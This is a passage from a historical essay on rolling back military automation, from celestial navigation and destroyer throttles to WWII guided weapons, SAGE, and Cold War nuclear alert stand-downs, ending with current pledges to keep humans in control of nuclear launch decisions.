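For centuries, sailors found their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and looking up the result in tables. A good sextant reading locates a ship to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within a few yards. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching this method, called celestial navigation, in 2006. The Navy brought it back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or attack GPS.

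The reversal was cheap. Dollar figures are hard to find, but a sextant costs little compared with other equipment on a warship's bridge, and the academy's new lessons took only a few hours. The Navy could also draw on skills and materials that others had maintained. Merchant marine schools had kept teaching celestial navigation because officers on ocean-going ships needed it for their licenses, and the US and British governments still published the annual Nautical Almanac, which lists the positions of the sun, moon, planets and main stars.

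A few hours in a classroom can't make someone as fluent as a navigator who took star sights every clear evening for years. The lessons restored a basic understanding and a pool of people who could improve quickly if needed. That may be enough for a ship that has lost GPS in mid-ocean. A secret military system would be much harder to bring back, because no civilian school would have kept teaching it.

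### Throttles return after the McCain collision

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. The crew thought they had lost control of the ship. In fact, a mix-up over the touchscreen controls had left them running the throttles at different speeds, which turned the destroyer into the tanker's path, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers in wake of USS McCain*. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

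The National Transportation Safety Board named weak Navy oversight and poor training as the main causes, ClearanceJobs reported. It also concluded that the touchscreen design had made the operators' errors more likely, according to Task & Purpose. A sailor can see and feel whether two physical throttles are in the same position, but a touchscreen gives no such feedback. The Navy had trained the sailors badly on a complicated new control; they had not forgotten an old skill through years of disuse.

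The Navy surveyed its crews after the accident, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quoted Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programs, calling the touchscreen helm "just overly complex". The Navy planned to begin replacing it within 18 to 24 months, starting with one destroyer in the summer of 2020.

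Galinis described the new throttles as almost a kit that would be relatively easy to install, but the Navy still had to award a contract, develop and test hardware and software, send engineers to each ship and retrain the crews. In May 2023, nearly four years after the announcement, sailors from USS Fitzgerald, which had its own fatal collision in 2017, were still practicing in a Philadelphia laboratory. Their ship would not receive its new bridge system with physical throttles until the following year, according to Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

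The Navy gave sailors back a physical control but kept the computerized bridge around it. Conditions were unusually favorable because the users wanted the change, senior officers agreed and ten deaths had made the problem impossible to ignore, yet rolling back this one piece of equipment still took years. Restoring an entire manual method, with its equipment, school and crews, would probably take much longer.

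### Skills that nobody needs back

Some skills are not worth this effort. Bainbridge accepted that when a process can fail within seconds, people can't step in usefully and the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process. Ballistic missile defense is similar, so training a crew to calculate intercepts by hand would be a waste.

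Practicing without a machine can also do harm. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 7.6 more examinations per hundred when they used AI. If the software caused all of that difference, doctors who worked without it one day in five to stay in practice would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients per hundred. An army takes a similar risk when it has its crews practice by hand on live equipment, though it can avoid much of that risk by using a simulator.

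A manual skill is worth keeping if people can do the job by hand in time, a fault or an enemy might disable the machine, and relearning the skill would take longer than the likely warning before another war. Celestial navigation meets the first two conditions, but people can learn it fairly quickly, so a navy needs only a modest number of experts. Judging whether an object on a radar screen is a friendly aircraft meets all three. Manual plotting in the invented port battery might also meet all three, if the crew could plot quickly enough to defend the port against slower aircraft.

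An army can preserve such a skill without keeping everyone trained. In the illustration, the army that closed its course still had 20 of its 100 operators after ten years, but many were out of practice and none were teaching. By training three people a year, it could have kept 20 in regular practice and maintained a small school to expand when it changed its mind.

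## Demobilization: which automatic weapons of the Second World War survived 1945

In 1945 the United States began sending most of its armed forces home at once. About 12 million people were serving when the war ended, and about 1.6 million two years later. By contrast, an army that only closes a training course can take ten years to lose most of its trained operators. The US services also cancelled contracts for equipment of every kind. These cuts affected many automatic weapons within the same few months, so comparing what became of them is fairer than comparing weapons from different decades.

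The radar-directed guns that defended London and Antwerp ended the war with an excellent reputation. Two US Navy weapons, the TDR-1 assault drone and the Bat glide bomb, also hit targets in combat, but the Navy largely abandoned them.

### The guns that shot down the V-1

The V-1 was a small, pilotless German jet aircraft that carried about 1,900 pounds of explosive. A compass and gyroscopes kept it on course while a propeller on its nose counted off the distance to the target (Backus, *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile*, 1971). It flew at about 380 miles an hour, so if a shell took ten seconds to reach it, a gun firing at it had to aim about a mile ahead.

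Three American devices made shooting down aircraft much easier. The SCR-584 radar locked onto a target and followed it automatically. The M-9 gun director, an electrical computer, used the radar's measurements to calculate where the target would be when the shell arrived, and motors turned the gun to that point. The proximity fuze, a tiny radio set inside the shell, set off the explosive when the shell passed close to an aircraft. With older fuzes, crews had to predict the range, and if a shell was moving at 1,500 feet a second, an error of a tenth of a second put the explosion 150 feet from where it should have been.

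People still loaded the guns, chose the targets and decided whether to track them by radar or through a telescope. Army officers and Bell Labs engineers who toured the batteries in the summer of 1944 thought managing both radar and telescope tracking demanded too much concentration.

At first the guns destroyed less than 10 percent of the V-1s they engaged. They stood inland on the Kent Downs, where trees and buildings blocked their view and British fighters kept chasing V-1s into their zone. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, ordered almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 people to the coast. The figures below come from the British official history, as reproduced in Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*.

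| | 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 15 July to 5 September 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-1s launched | 4,361 | 4,656 |
| Observed by the defenses | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 | 1,198 |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 | 847 |
| Destroyed by balloons | 55 | 176 |
| Reached London | 1,270 | 1,070 |

Automation was only part of the reason the guns improved. On the coast they also had a clear field of fire and a zone to themselves, and power-driven guns were replacing mobile ones that crews aimed by hand. But by one wartime estimate, the new fuze was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the old one. With the new radars and fuzes, the power-driven guns needed 100 to 150 rounds for each V-1 instead of 600. In the first week after the move, the guns destroyed 17 percent of the V-1s they engaged, and in the seventh week they destroyed 74 percent. Since the guns were already on the coast in the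 first week, most of the later rise probably came from the new equipment and from crews learning to use it.

At Antwerp, which the Germans attacked with V-1s from October 1944 to March 1945, the defenders destroyed over 70 percent of the more than 2,500 that threatened the port area, and only 211 landed there. Backus attributes much of the success in detecting them to the V-1's constant course, speed and height. This also suited the M-9, whose predictions assumed level flight. Bomber crews had learned to change course and height under fire, so the guns had their best results against an unusually predictable target.

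### A drone cancelled before its first combat mission

The TDR-1 grew out of the radio-controlled aircraft used for target practice. According to Early Radio History, the Navy's senior officer, Admiral William Standley, heard from British officers in 1935 how much their gunners learned by firing at these aircraft, and he came home determined to get some. By 1941, television and the radar altimeter had made it possible to turn such an aircraft into a weapon.

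According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *TDR-1 Edna III*, a ground crew launched the TDR-1 drone and handed control to an Avenger torpedo bomber already in the air. The drone had very little autonomy, since an operator in the back of the Avenger watched the view from its nose on a five-inch screen and steered it into the target. The Navy gave the program low priority for scarce materials, so the manufacturer built the airframe from pressed wood and from steel tubing that the Schwinn bicycle company supplied.

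On 30 July 1944 a Navy unit called STAG-1 flew four TDR-1 drones at a Japanese freighter stranded near Guadalcanal. Three struck the ship and two exploded as planned, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and commanders at Pearl Harbor approved combat missions after seeing the film. But the Bureau of Aeronautics, which supplied the Navy's aircraft, persuaded Admiral Ernest King, the service's senior officer, that the Navy didn't need the drone. *Navy Assault Drones (1936-1944)* (2018) dates the program's end to 8 September. STAG-1 flew its first combat mission nineteen days later, on 27 September, according to Pacific Wrecks.

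The unit went on using the drones it had. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 31 hits from 50 launches (62 percent), while the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* counts 18 from 46 (39 percent). The counts may differ partly because they define a hit differently. Weapons and Warfare reports that, of four drones used on 17 October, one failed because of a vacuum tube, one may have been shot down, one hit its objective and one hit a different target, which could be counted as a hit or a miss.

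The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* attributes the TDR-1's cancellation to delays, mediocre test results and the success of conventional weapons. The Navy's museum service cites American air superiority in the Pacific, which made precision weapons less urgent. Both explanations are plausible. Demobilization was not the cause, since the Navy gave up the TDR-1 almost a year before Japan surrendered. The weapon's combat results came too late to affect the decision.

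After the war, unmanned aircraft went back to serving as targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Horizon* (1988). Gunners still needed targets for practice in peacetime. The article quotes Major Ken Thurman, an Air Force drone specialist, as saying "we've always emphasized unmanned air vehicles during wars, but deemphasized them after wars." Thurman was presenting a new drone program as a break with that habit, so he had some reason to make earlier drones look neglected.

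### The Bat glide bomb

Bat was much more automatic than the TDR-1. It was a bomb with wings, a tail and a radar that homed in on the echo from a ship. The crew of a patrol bomber picked the ship and released the bomb, which then steered itself. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, it would probably count as semi-autonomous because people selected the target. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* calls it the first fully automatic guided missile to succeed in combat, but NIST is describing its own work, since it helped develop Bat when it was called the National Bureau of Standards.

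The Navy used Bat only in the last months of the Pacific war, from April 1945, and sank or damaged several Japanese ships with it. Those were too few ships to establish how reliable it was. Close to shore, its radar could fail to distinguish a ship from the land.

Bat also ran out of targets. The engineer Dickieson recalls in *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs* that American work on guided bombs began partly in response to German submarines, which were sinking an average of 175,000 tons of shipping a month in 1941. By the time Bat was ready, the Allies had beaten the submarines and Japan had few large ships left at sea. After the war, the Soviet Union had only a modest surface fleet. The Navy kept Bat for a while under a new designation but had dropped it by the mid-1950s. The lack of targets is the most likely reason, though the decision is less well documented than King's on the TDR-1.

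### How gun control led to SAGE

The anti-aircraft guns didn't last long either. An American battalion was still practicing with 120 mm guns in about 1952, according to *Pre-Nike (Anti Aircraft Guns)*, but jet bombers were getting too fast and flying too high for them. Britain closed its Anti-Aircraft Command in 1955. Two years later Duncan Sandys, who had championed the guns in 1944 and was now defence minister, decided that missiles should replace the Royal Air Force's fighters.

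The laboratories lasted longer than the weapons. According to HistoryCentral, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University handed its work on the proximity fuze, which it had developed, to the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance in December 1944 to concentrate on a guided anti-aircraft missile. The Bell Labs engineers behind the M-9 went on to work on the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles. Bell Labs later helped design Safeguard, and Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic.

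The wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology closed at the end of 1945, but its staff passed on its methods in a long series of textbooks published from 1947 onward. During the war the laboratory had also been designing the Mark 56, an automatic gun control system for warships. In April 1945 Ivan Getting, the physicist in charge, told the Navy that people guess wrongly, panic in battle and react slowly. The argument suited a Navy that was about to lose most of its sailors. When the war ended, only five prototypes were on order and none was finished, but in October 1945 the Bureau of Ordnance ordered a hundred. The Mark 56 reached the fleet in 1947 and was standard equipment into the 1970s.

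Another MIT group, which had worked on motors for aiming guns, was building a flight simulator for the Navy. Its leader, Jay Forrester, decided that the simulator needed a digital computer fast enough to respond to a pilot immediately. Building that computer, called Whirlwind, became the whole project. By 1949 the Navy was losing patience with its cost, and officials planned to cut its funding sharply.

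### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, an MIT physicist who had worked at the Radiation Laboratory, was alarmed at how poorly the United States could defend itself against bombers, and by the end of the year the Air Force had put him in charge of a committee on the problem. In January 1950 he learned about Whirlwind. It could process radar reports as they came in, which was what his committee needed, and within a few months the Air Force had agreed to pay part of the cost.

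The Korean War began that June. North Korea couldn't bomb American cities, but many officials feared that its invasion was the first move in a wider war with the Soviet Union. US defense spending more than tripled over the next three years, and in 1951 MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to develop air defense for the armed services. Its main product was the Semiautomatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The atomic test had given Whirlwind a new purpose before the war, and the war made it possible to pay for a national network.

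Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, doubts that SAGE was simply a rational answer to Soviet bombers. He applies the "garbage-can model" from organizational sociology, in which problems and solutions arise independently and sometimes join unpredictably. Whirlwind fits this model well, since it existed before anybody wanted it for air defense. But without the Soviet threat, the Air Force would have had little reason to rescue an expensive Navy computer.

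### What SAGE did, and why it closed

SAGE extended the M-9's task from one gun to a large part of a continent. Many radar stations sent data to its large direction centers, where computers turned the data into tracks, predicted where each aircraft was going and calculated how a fighter or missile could intercept it.

Human controllers selected objects on their screens with light guns, judged which aircraft were hostile, and assigned weapons to them. The center could send steering instructions straight to a fighter, but the pilot on board still carried out the attack. SAGE was therefore closer to the approval setting than to the veto setting.

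At the end of 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centers at a cost of $1.16 billion. It built 22, and by 1962 the program cost $2 billion a year. When the Canadian center at North Bay opened in 1963, five others had already closed. More closed between 1966 and 1969, and the last six shut in 1983, when newer control centers replaced them.

Volmar attributes the decline mainly to the Soviet Union's decision to spend its money on missiles, which SAGE could not stop, instead of a large bomber force. The centers would also have been easy targets, and in 1959 the Air Force suspended a plan to put improved centers deep underground. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, argued that SAGE would not have worked in a war, because an enemy could easily have jammed it and officials had fudged the tests. Nobody can be sure, because SAGE was never used in a war.

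SAGE's powerful supporters and large contractors help to explain why it grew so quickly, but they couldn't keep it at that size. The System Development Corporation, which wrote its software, once earned $40 million a year from air defense. That fell to $15 million by 1969 and $5 million by 1971. In September 1970 the company's own SAGE computer was in the parking lot for a scrap dealer to collect.

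### Performance, mission or a home

A weapon might survive a war because it worked well, because its job continued, or because an established organization wanted it.

| System | Combat record by 1945 | Job after the war | Organization behind it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar-directed guns | Strong against V-1s | Defense against bombers | Army and Navy gunnery branches | In use until missiles replaced them |
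| Mark 56 | None | Defense of ships | Bureau of Ordnance | Ordered in October 1945, standard into the 1970s |
| Whirlwind | None | None in air defense until 1950 | MIT, with Navy money | Became the basis of SAGE |
| TDR-1 | Disputed, and all of it after cancellation | Little demand while crewed aircraft were doing well | A small unit, with the Bureau of Aeronautics against it | Cancelled in September 1944 |
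| Bat | Several ships | Few enemy ships to attack | Bureau of Ordnance and the National Bureau of Standards | Dropped by the mid-1950s |

A weapon did not need a combat record to survive 1945, since the Mark 56 and Whirlwind had none. Accounts of performance also depend on the organizations that give them. Over the whole V-1 campaign, guns destroyed 1,878 and fighters 1,846, and the Army and the Air Force argued for years about whose idea it had been to move the guns. Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler, who drafted the plan for Hill, suspected that the Army's version was meant to keep its guns out of Air Force hands after the war. Alexander finds that the archives support Hill and Ambler.

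A continuing mission explains more of the cases. It fits the guns, the target drones, the fate of Bat, and SAGE, which grew with the fear of bombers and shrank as missiles replaced them. But almost any weapon that survived can be given a mission in hindsight. In October 1945 no enemy was threatening American warships from the air. The Navy could reasonably expect that one eventually would, but by the same reasoning it could have expected to need Bat.

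The four years between Japan's surrender and the first Soviet atomic test are the best available check on whether military automation needs a threat to survive, because the old threat had gone and the new one was not yet urgent. The Whirlwind computer was funded for most of that period by Navy money for another purpose, so an institution's support can keep a technology alive without a military threat. The Navy had also sustained an earlier project, a flying bomb that missed by as much as two miles in tests during the First World War. The contractor left after the armistice, but naval officers continued the development work for the next 20 years, according to Naval Aviation News' *Armed Robots* (1973).

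An organizational home was not enough to sustain Bat, and it might not have been enough for Whirlwind if the Air Force had arrived a year later. The most reasonable reading is that organizations kept these technologies going for a few years and a new threat determined which ones grew. Five systems can't prove this. The guns had a good record, a mission and a home, while the TDR-1 was weak on all three when King cancelled it, so neither case shows which factor mattered most.

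The Navy used attack drones again during the Korean War. In August and September 1952, it loaded bombs onto six radio-controlled Hellcat fighters, a type it had been using as gunnery targets. Operators in other aircraft steered them by television toward targets in North Korea, much as STAG-1 had done with its drones eight years earlier.

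## Standing down by order: nuclear alert forces during and after the Cold War

Most of the weapons that the US services gave up after 1945 were phased out over months or years, as contracts ended and units closed. A nuclear *alert posture* can end within hours because it is a standing instruction, such as to keep a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons and its crew ready to take off within 15 minutes. When the instruction is cancelled, the services still have the bomber and its weapons.

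On the evening of 27 September 1991, President Bush (1991), in *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, ordered all American strategic bombers off alert, and they were off alert by the next afternoon. He also ordered home the short-range nuclear weapons that the Army kept abroad and the Navy kept on its ships. That withdrawal took until the following summer, when Bush (1992), in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, announced that it was complete. START, the treaty he had signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in July 1991, gave both countries seven years to reduce their long-range missiles and bombers.

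The Cold War is only loosely an example of what happens after a war. American and Soviet forces never fought each other openly, so there is no ceasefire to count from, and some alert arrangements ended while the confrontation was still going on. But the people on alert lived much as they would have in wartime. General John Chain, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, told them in 1987 that they had "fought their war of deterrence every day for over 30 years". The command's official history, Strategic Air Command (1991), reprints his message. The confrontation was also followed by a long quiet period, which most wars lack. Washington and Moscow did not officially treat each other as enemies for more than two decades, until Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

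Many of these arrangements relied more on people under orders than on machines. But an alert order resembles a machine's operating mode, because it specifies in advance what a crew will do when a signal arrives.

### Bombers in the air

SAC put its first bombers on ground alert in October 1957, fearing that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy them at their bases. Its commander, General Thomas Power, also wanted some in the air at all times. The main phase of this operation, called Chrome Dome, began in 1961. It kept up to 12 B-52s armed with nuclear bombs in the air on 24-hour flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC flew as many as 75 such missions a day.

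On 17 January 1966, a B-52 preparing to refuel off the coast of Spain approached its tanker slightly too fast and hit the boom. Both aircraft crashed, seven of the eleven men aboard died, and four nuclear bombs fell near the village of Palomares. The conventional explosive in two of them exploded on impact and scattered plutonium. American teams removed 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and the Navy needed 80 days to recover the fourth bomb from the sea.

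On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 near Greenland because the crew had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. Six of the seven men aboard survived. The aircraft hit the sea ice near Thule air base, and all four of its nuclear bombs broke apart. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory. Yet for almost a decade, four to eight bombs had been in Greenland's airspace at any time, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons removed from its airborne alert aircraft.

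Some of these flights watched Thule's missile-warning radar so that, if it went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that if one of the planes had crashed there, it could have knocked out the radar and looked like the attack its crew was supposed to confirm.

In its history, Strategic Air Command maintains that the two accidents helped end airborne alert but were not enough on their own. It says the flights had also become too expensive and missiles could now do the job. Its account of the accidents is unreliable, since it describes the team at Thule recovering four weapons that had in fact disintegrated. But the point about missiles is supported by its figures, which show the number on alert rising from five at the end of 1960 to 955 at the end of 1967.

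The timing suggests that the accidents led SAC to end the flights. SAC's tables list 12 armed B-52s in the air at the end of 1965, three at the end of 1966 and none after Thule. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the reduction before Palomares, which agrees with the tables only if SAC made it in the first two weeks of January 1966.) Missiles probably explain why the Air Force could do without the flights, but it gave them up when it did because of the crashes. SAC continued to monitor Thule afterward, and in December 1969 it briefed Danish officials on a mission that carried no bombs and avoided Greenland's airspace.

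### The flying command post

From 3 February 1961 SAC also kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general and a small staff aboard. If an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska, they could take command of the surviving forces. From 1967 they could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio.

In late 1989 Chain proposed ending the continuous flights to save money. Defense leaders refused at once because they thought it would send the Soviets the wrong signal while democracy in Eastern Europe was still insecure. They reconsidered a few months later because the threat had receded, they had more confidence in the warning systems, and the pressure to cut costs had grown. The continuous flights ended on 24 July 1990, after more than 29 years.

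The rollback was only partial. Aircraft still flew at random times each week, and others waited on the ground, ready to take off. The United States also kept the ability to launch missiles from the air. In 2016, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota used the airborne command post to rehearse a launch electronically, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

### One afternoon in September 1991

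Bombers stayed on ground alert for 23 years after Thule, but in dwindling numbers. The table gives SAC's year-end figures, excluding a few missiles that carried radios instead of warheads.

| End of year | Bombers on ground alert | Long-range missiles on alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 428 | 5 |
| 1964 | 464 | 864 |
| 1967 | 223 | 955 |
| 1972 | 49 | 954 |
| 1980 | 101 | 1,026 |
| 1990 | 53 | 951 |

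The number of bombers peaked at 625 in 1962. In 1972, SAC had only 49 of the 174 bombers it required on alert, mainly because the Vietnam War had taken so many aircraft and crews. The war had reduced the nuclear alert force more than any agreement with Moscow. After American bombing in Southeast Asia ended in 1973, the number of bombers on alert rose again to 126.

By September 1991 only about 40 bombers remained on alert. Bush said he was standing them down because a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with little or no warning was "no longer a realistic threat". The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and a coup by Communist hard-liners in Moscow had failed the month before. He did not want to negotiate over short-range weapons, because they would have stayed in place during the talks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) quotes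 Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for his National Security Council, recalling that a very small group had prepared the whole package in three weeks.

The morning after the speech, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney signed the order, and crews at twelve bases began unloading the bombers. At 2:59 p.m., General George Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, learned that they had finished. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991) put the number of bombers at 280, probably the whole force covered by the order. The order also applied to 450 Minuteman II missiles that START would have retired anyway. Launch crews removed the control panels and codes needed to fire them. Over the next two days, maintenance crews went to every silo and set a switch that blocked a launch.

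Gorbachev replied on 5 October by taking Soviet bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) closed in June 1992. General Lee Butler, its last commander, wrote in a history of SAC that winning the Cold War had made the command unnecessary. If the ratchet view were right, we would not expect the head of a powerful command to say so. But SAC's bombers and missiles went to other Air Force commands, and the new US Strategic Command moved into its old building.

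An order can also raise the alert level. The National Security Archive's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* describes how Richard Nixon secretly put nuclear bombers on a higher alert for nearly three weeks in October 1969. After the 1991 stand-down, Strategic Air Command could have rearmed its bombers within 24 hours.

### Permission given in advance

In the 1950s American air defenders could not reliably hit fast, high-flying bombers. A nuclear warhead made up for poor aim by destroying everything within a wide area. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defense and giving the military advance permission to use them, because there might be no time to ask the president. Dwight Eisenhower signed the authorization in April 1956, and the first of these weapons, the Genie rocket, entered service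 the following January. By 1961 nuclear air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

Eisenhower later approved broader instructions for other emergencies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how a few top commanders could use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked the United States or a major American force abroad and the commanders could not reach the president in time. The permission lasted only until they could reach him. Eisenhower revised the drafts himself because he feared that someone might assume this authority because of an accident or bad information. He thought that passing it down to a local commander would be "getting pretty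 far out". The instructions still allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

The Cuban missile crisis showed how equipment can limit a leader's choices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air defenders around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless there were signs of a wider attack. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defense, warned them that most Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. An officer in the Pentagon's war room found that 34 sites across the country had two each. The restriction could work in Florida, where the Army had sent a battalion with 72 conventional missiles, but elsewhere it would have left most Nike-Hercules batteries with almost nothing to fire.

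John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved a similar version in 1964, although from 1965 air defenders could use their authority only under severe restrictions. The United States retired its last nuclear air-defense weapons in 1986. By then the Soviet threat came mainly from missiles, which these weapons could not stop, and conventional anti-aircraft missiles had become much more accurate. These are the most likely reasons for the retirement, though the government's own explanation is harder to establish than Bush's was in 1991. Retiring the weapons made any advance permission to use them irrelevant, whereas Bush withdrew the bombers' alert order but kept the bombers.

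### The missiles that stayed ready

After the stand-down, SAC still had 450 Minuteman III and 50 Peacekeeper land-based missiles on alert. The United States has since retired the Peacekeepers, but about 400 Minuteman IIIs remain ready to launch within minutes of an order. A missile from Russia would take roughly half an hour to reach them. Satellites would detect the heat of its engine almost at once, and radars would later confirm its course. Officers would need part of that half hour to assess the warning, send an order and launch, so a president might have ten minutes to decide. Firing before the incoming warheads land is called *launch under attack*.

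The warning network that makes this possible is heavily automated and has stayed in service since the Cold War, with new satellites and radars. Unlike SAGE, which tracked bombers for hours, it has to detect an attack within minutes. It has also produced false alarms. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe the United States would start a war with only five.

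People caught the error each time. Officials can say the safeguards worked, while critics of keeping forces on alert can reply that the safeguards depended on people having enough time and a reason to doubt the machine.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Most public information about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman. These sources agree on the main parts. Special rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Engineers tested the system in November 1984, and it went on duty in 1985.

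The two men describe three conditions for a launch. The leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and communications with the General Staff had to be down. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch the rockets. They say Soviet planners considered but rejected a fully automatic version. The claim that a computer could start a nuclear war alone is therefore poorly supported, although no outsider has inspected the equipment. Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real.

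The United States once had a similar system. From 1963, SAC kept rockets in Nebraska that could broadcast a recorded launch order. It later put the transmitters on Minuteman II missiles, and ten of these missiles were on alert at the end of 1990. None of the rockets or missiles worked without a person's order.

Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it had been improved. Both had a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain, and neither gave details that an outsider could check. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, mentioned Perimeter by its other name, the Dead Hand, in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but this is evidence only of its value as a threat.

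### Why the bombers came off alert and the missiles did not

A missile costs much less to keep ready than a bomber. In 1961 SAC needed 1.8 crews per bomber or tanker to keep half of them on alert. In 1990 it had 575 missile crews for 951 missiles on alert. The missiles also needed no tankers and burned no fuel while on alert.

Missiles in silos can have accidents too, though they don't collide with tankers or crash on allied territory as bombers did. In 1980 a Titan II exploded in its silo in Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing the warhead clear. The most feared missile accident, a launch on a false warning, has never happened, so it is harder to bring up in a budget meeting than a bomber crash that left plutonium on Spanish farmland. It may also be the greater danger, because a commander can recall a bomber on its way to a target but not a missile.

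Bomber stand-downs are also easier for the other side to verify than missile stand-downs. A satellite can photograph an empty alert apron, but not a safety switch in a silo, so Moscow had to rely on Washington's assurance that crews had set the switch in all 450 Minuteman II silos. Bush could accept some uncertainty about the Soviet reply because he was giving up little, and his remaining missiles and the submarines at sea could still have retaliated.

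Standing down the rest of the land-based missiles looked riskier, since a surprise attack might have destroyed them before anyone could make them ready again. Bush called silo-based missiles with several warheads the most unstable part of both arsenals. He sought to eliminate them by agreement, and in the meantime he kept the Peacekeepers, which carried up to ten warheads each, on alert.

### Whether to lower the alert of missiles

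The main argument for taking missiles off alert is that a few hours' delay would give people time to discover that a warning was false. Supporters add that the United States doesn't need to fire its land-based missiles quickly, because submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, carry most of its deployed long-range warheads. The Minuteman IIs also provide a precedent, since crews made 450 missiles safe in about three days without inviting an attack.

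Opponents reply that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis worse. If either side began returning its missiles to alert, the other might see this as preparation for war and rush to get its own ready first, or attack while its enemy was still unready. They also object to the phrase "hair-trigger alert", because a launch needs a presidential order, valid codes and several officers acting together. These safeguards protect well against a rogue crew but much less against a president who believes a false warning.

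The fear of a race to put missiles back on alert is reasonable for a country that depends on its silos to retaliate. It is less reasonable for the United States, which could leave its land-based missiles off alert during a crisis and rely on its submarines. Russia keeps more of its warheads on land, so an equal reduction in alert would weaken it more, and neither side could easily verify the other's compliance. The Minuteman II stand-down is also a limited precedent, because the United States was about to scrap those missiles and had no reason to return them to alert.

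In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this changed little in practice because crews could restore the old targets within minutes. George W. Bush said as a candidate in 2000 that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off high alert, and Barack Obama promised in 2008 to work with Russia to do so. As president, neither took the remaining land-based missiles off alert.

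The prompt-launch posture lasted through the years when Washington and Moscow were officially partners. This is good evidence that militaries keep wartime arrangements after a conflict ends, but not that they do so purely out of habit, because Russia still had thousands of warheads even when its intentions seemed friendly.

### Current policy and human control

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review kept the land-based missiles on daily alert. It said the United States could launch them under attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of its forces would survive a first strike. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended planning to put part of the future bomber fleet back on continuous alert, a practice Bush ended in 1991. The renewed alert would be a response to China as well as Russia.

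Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia, or about a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. The president makes the decision and isn't obliged to act on a warning.

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should make such decisions. Congress wrote a similar principle into that year's defense law. Russia did not join the 2022 pledge or the 2024 agreement.

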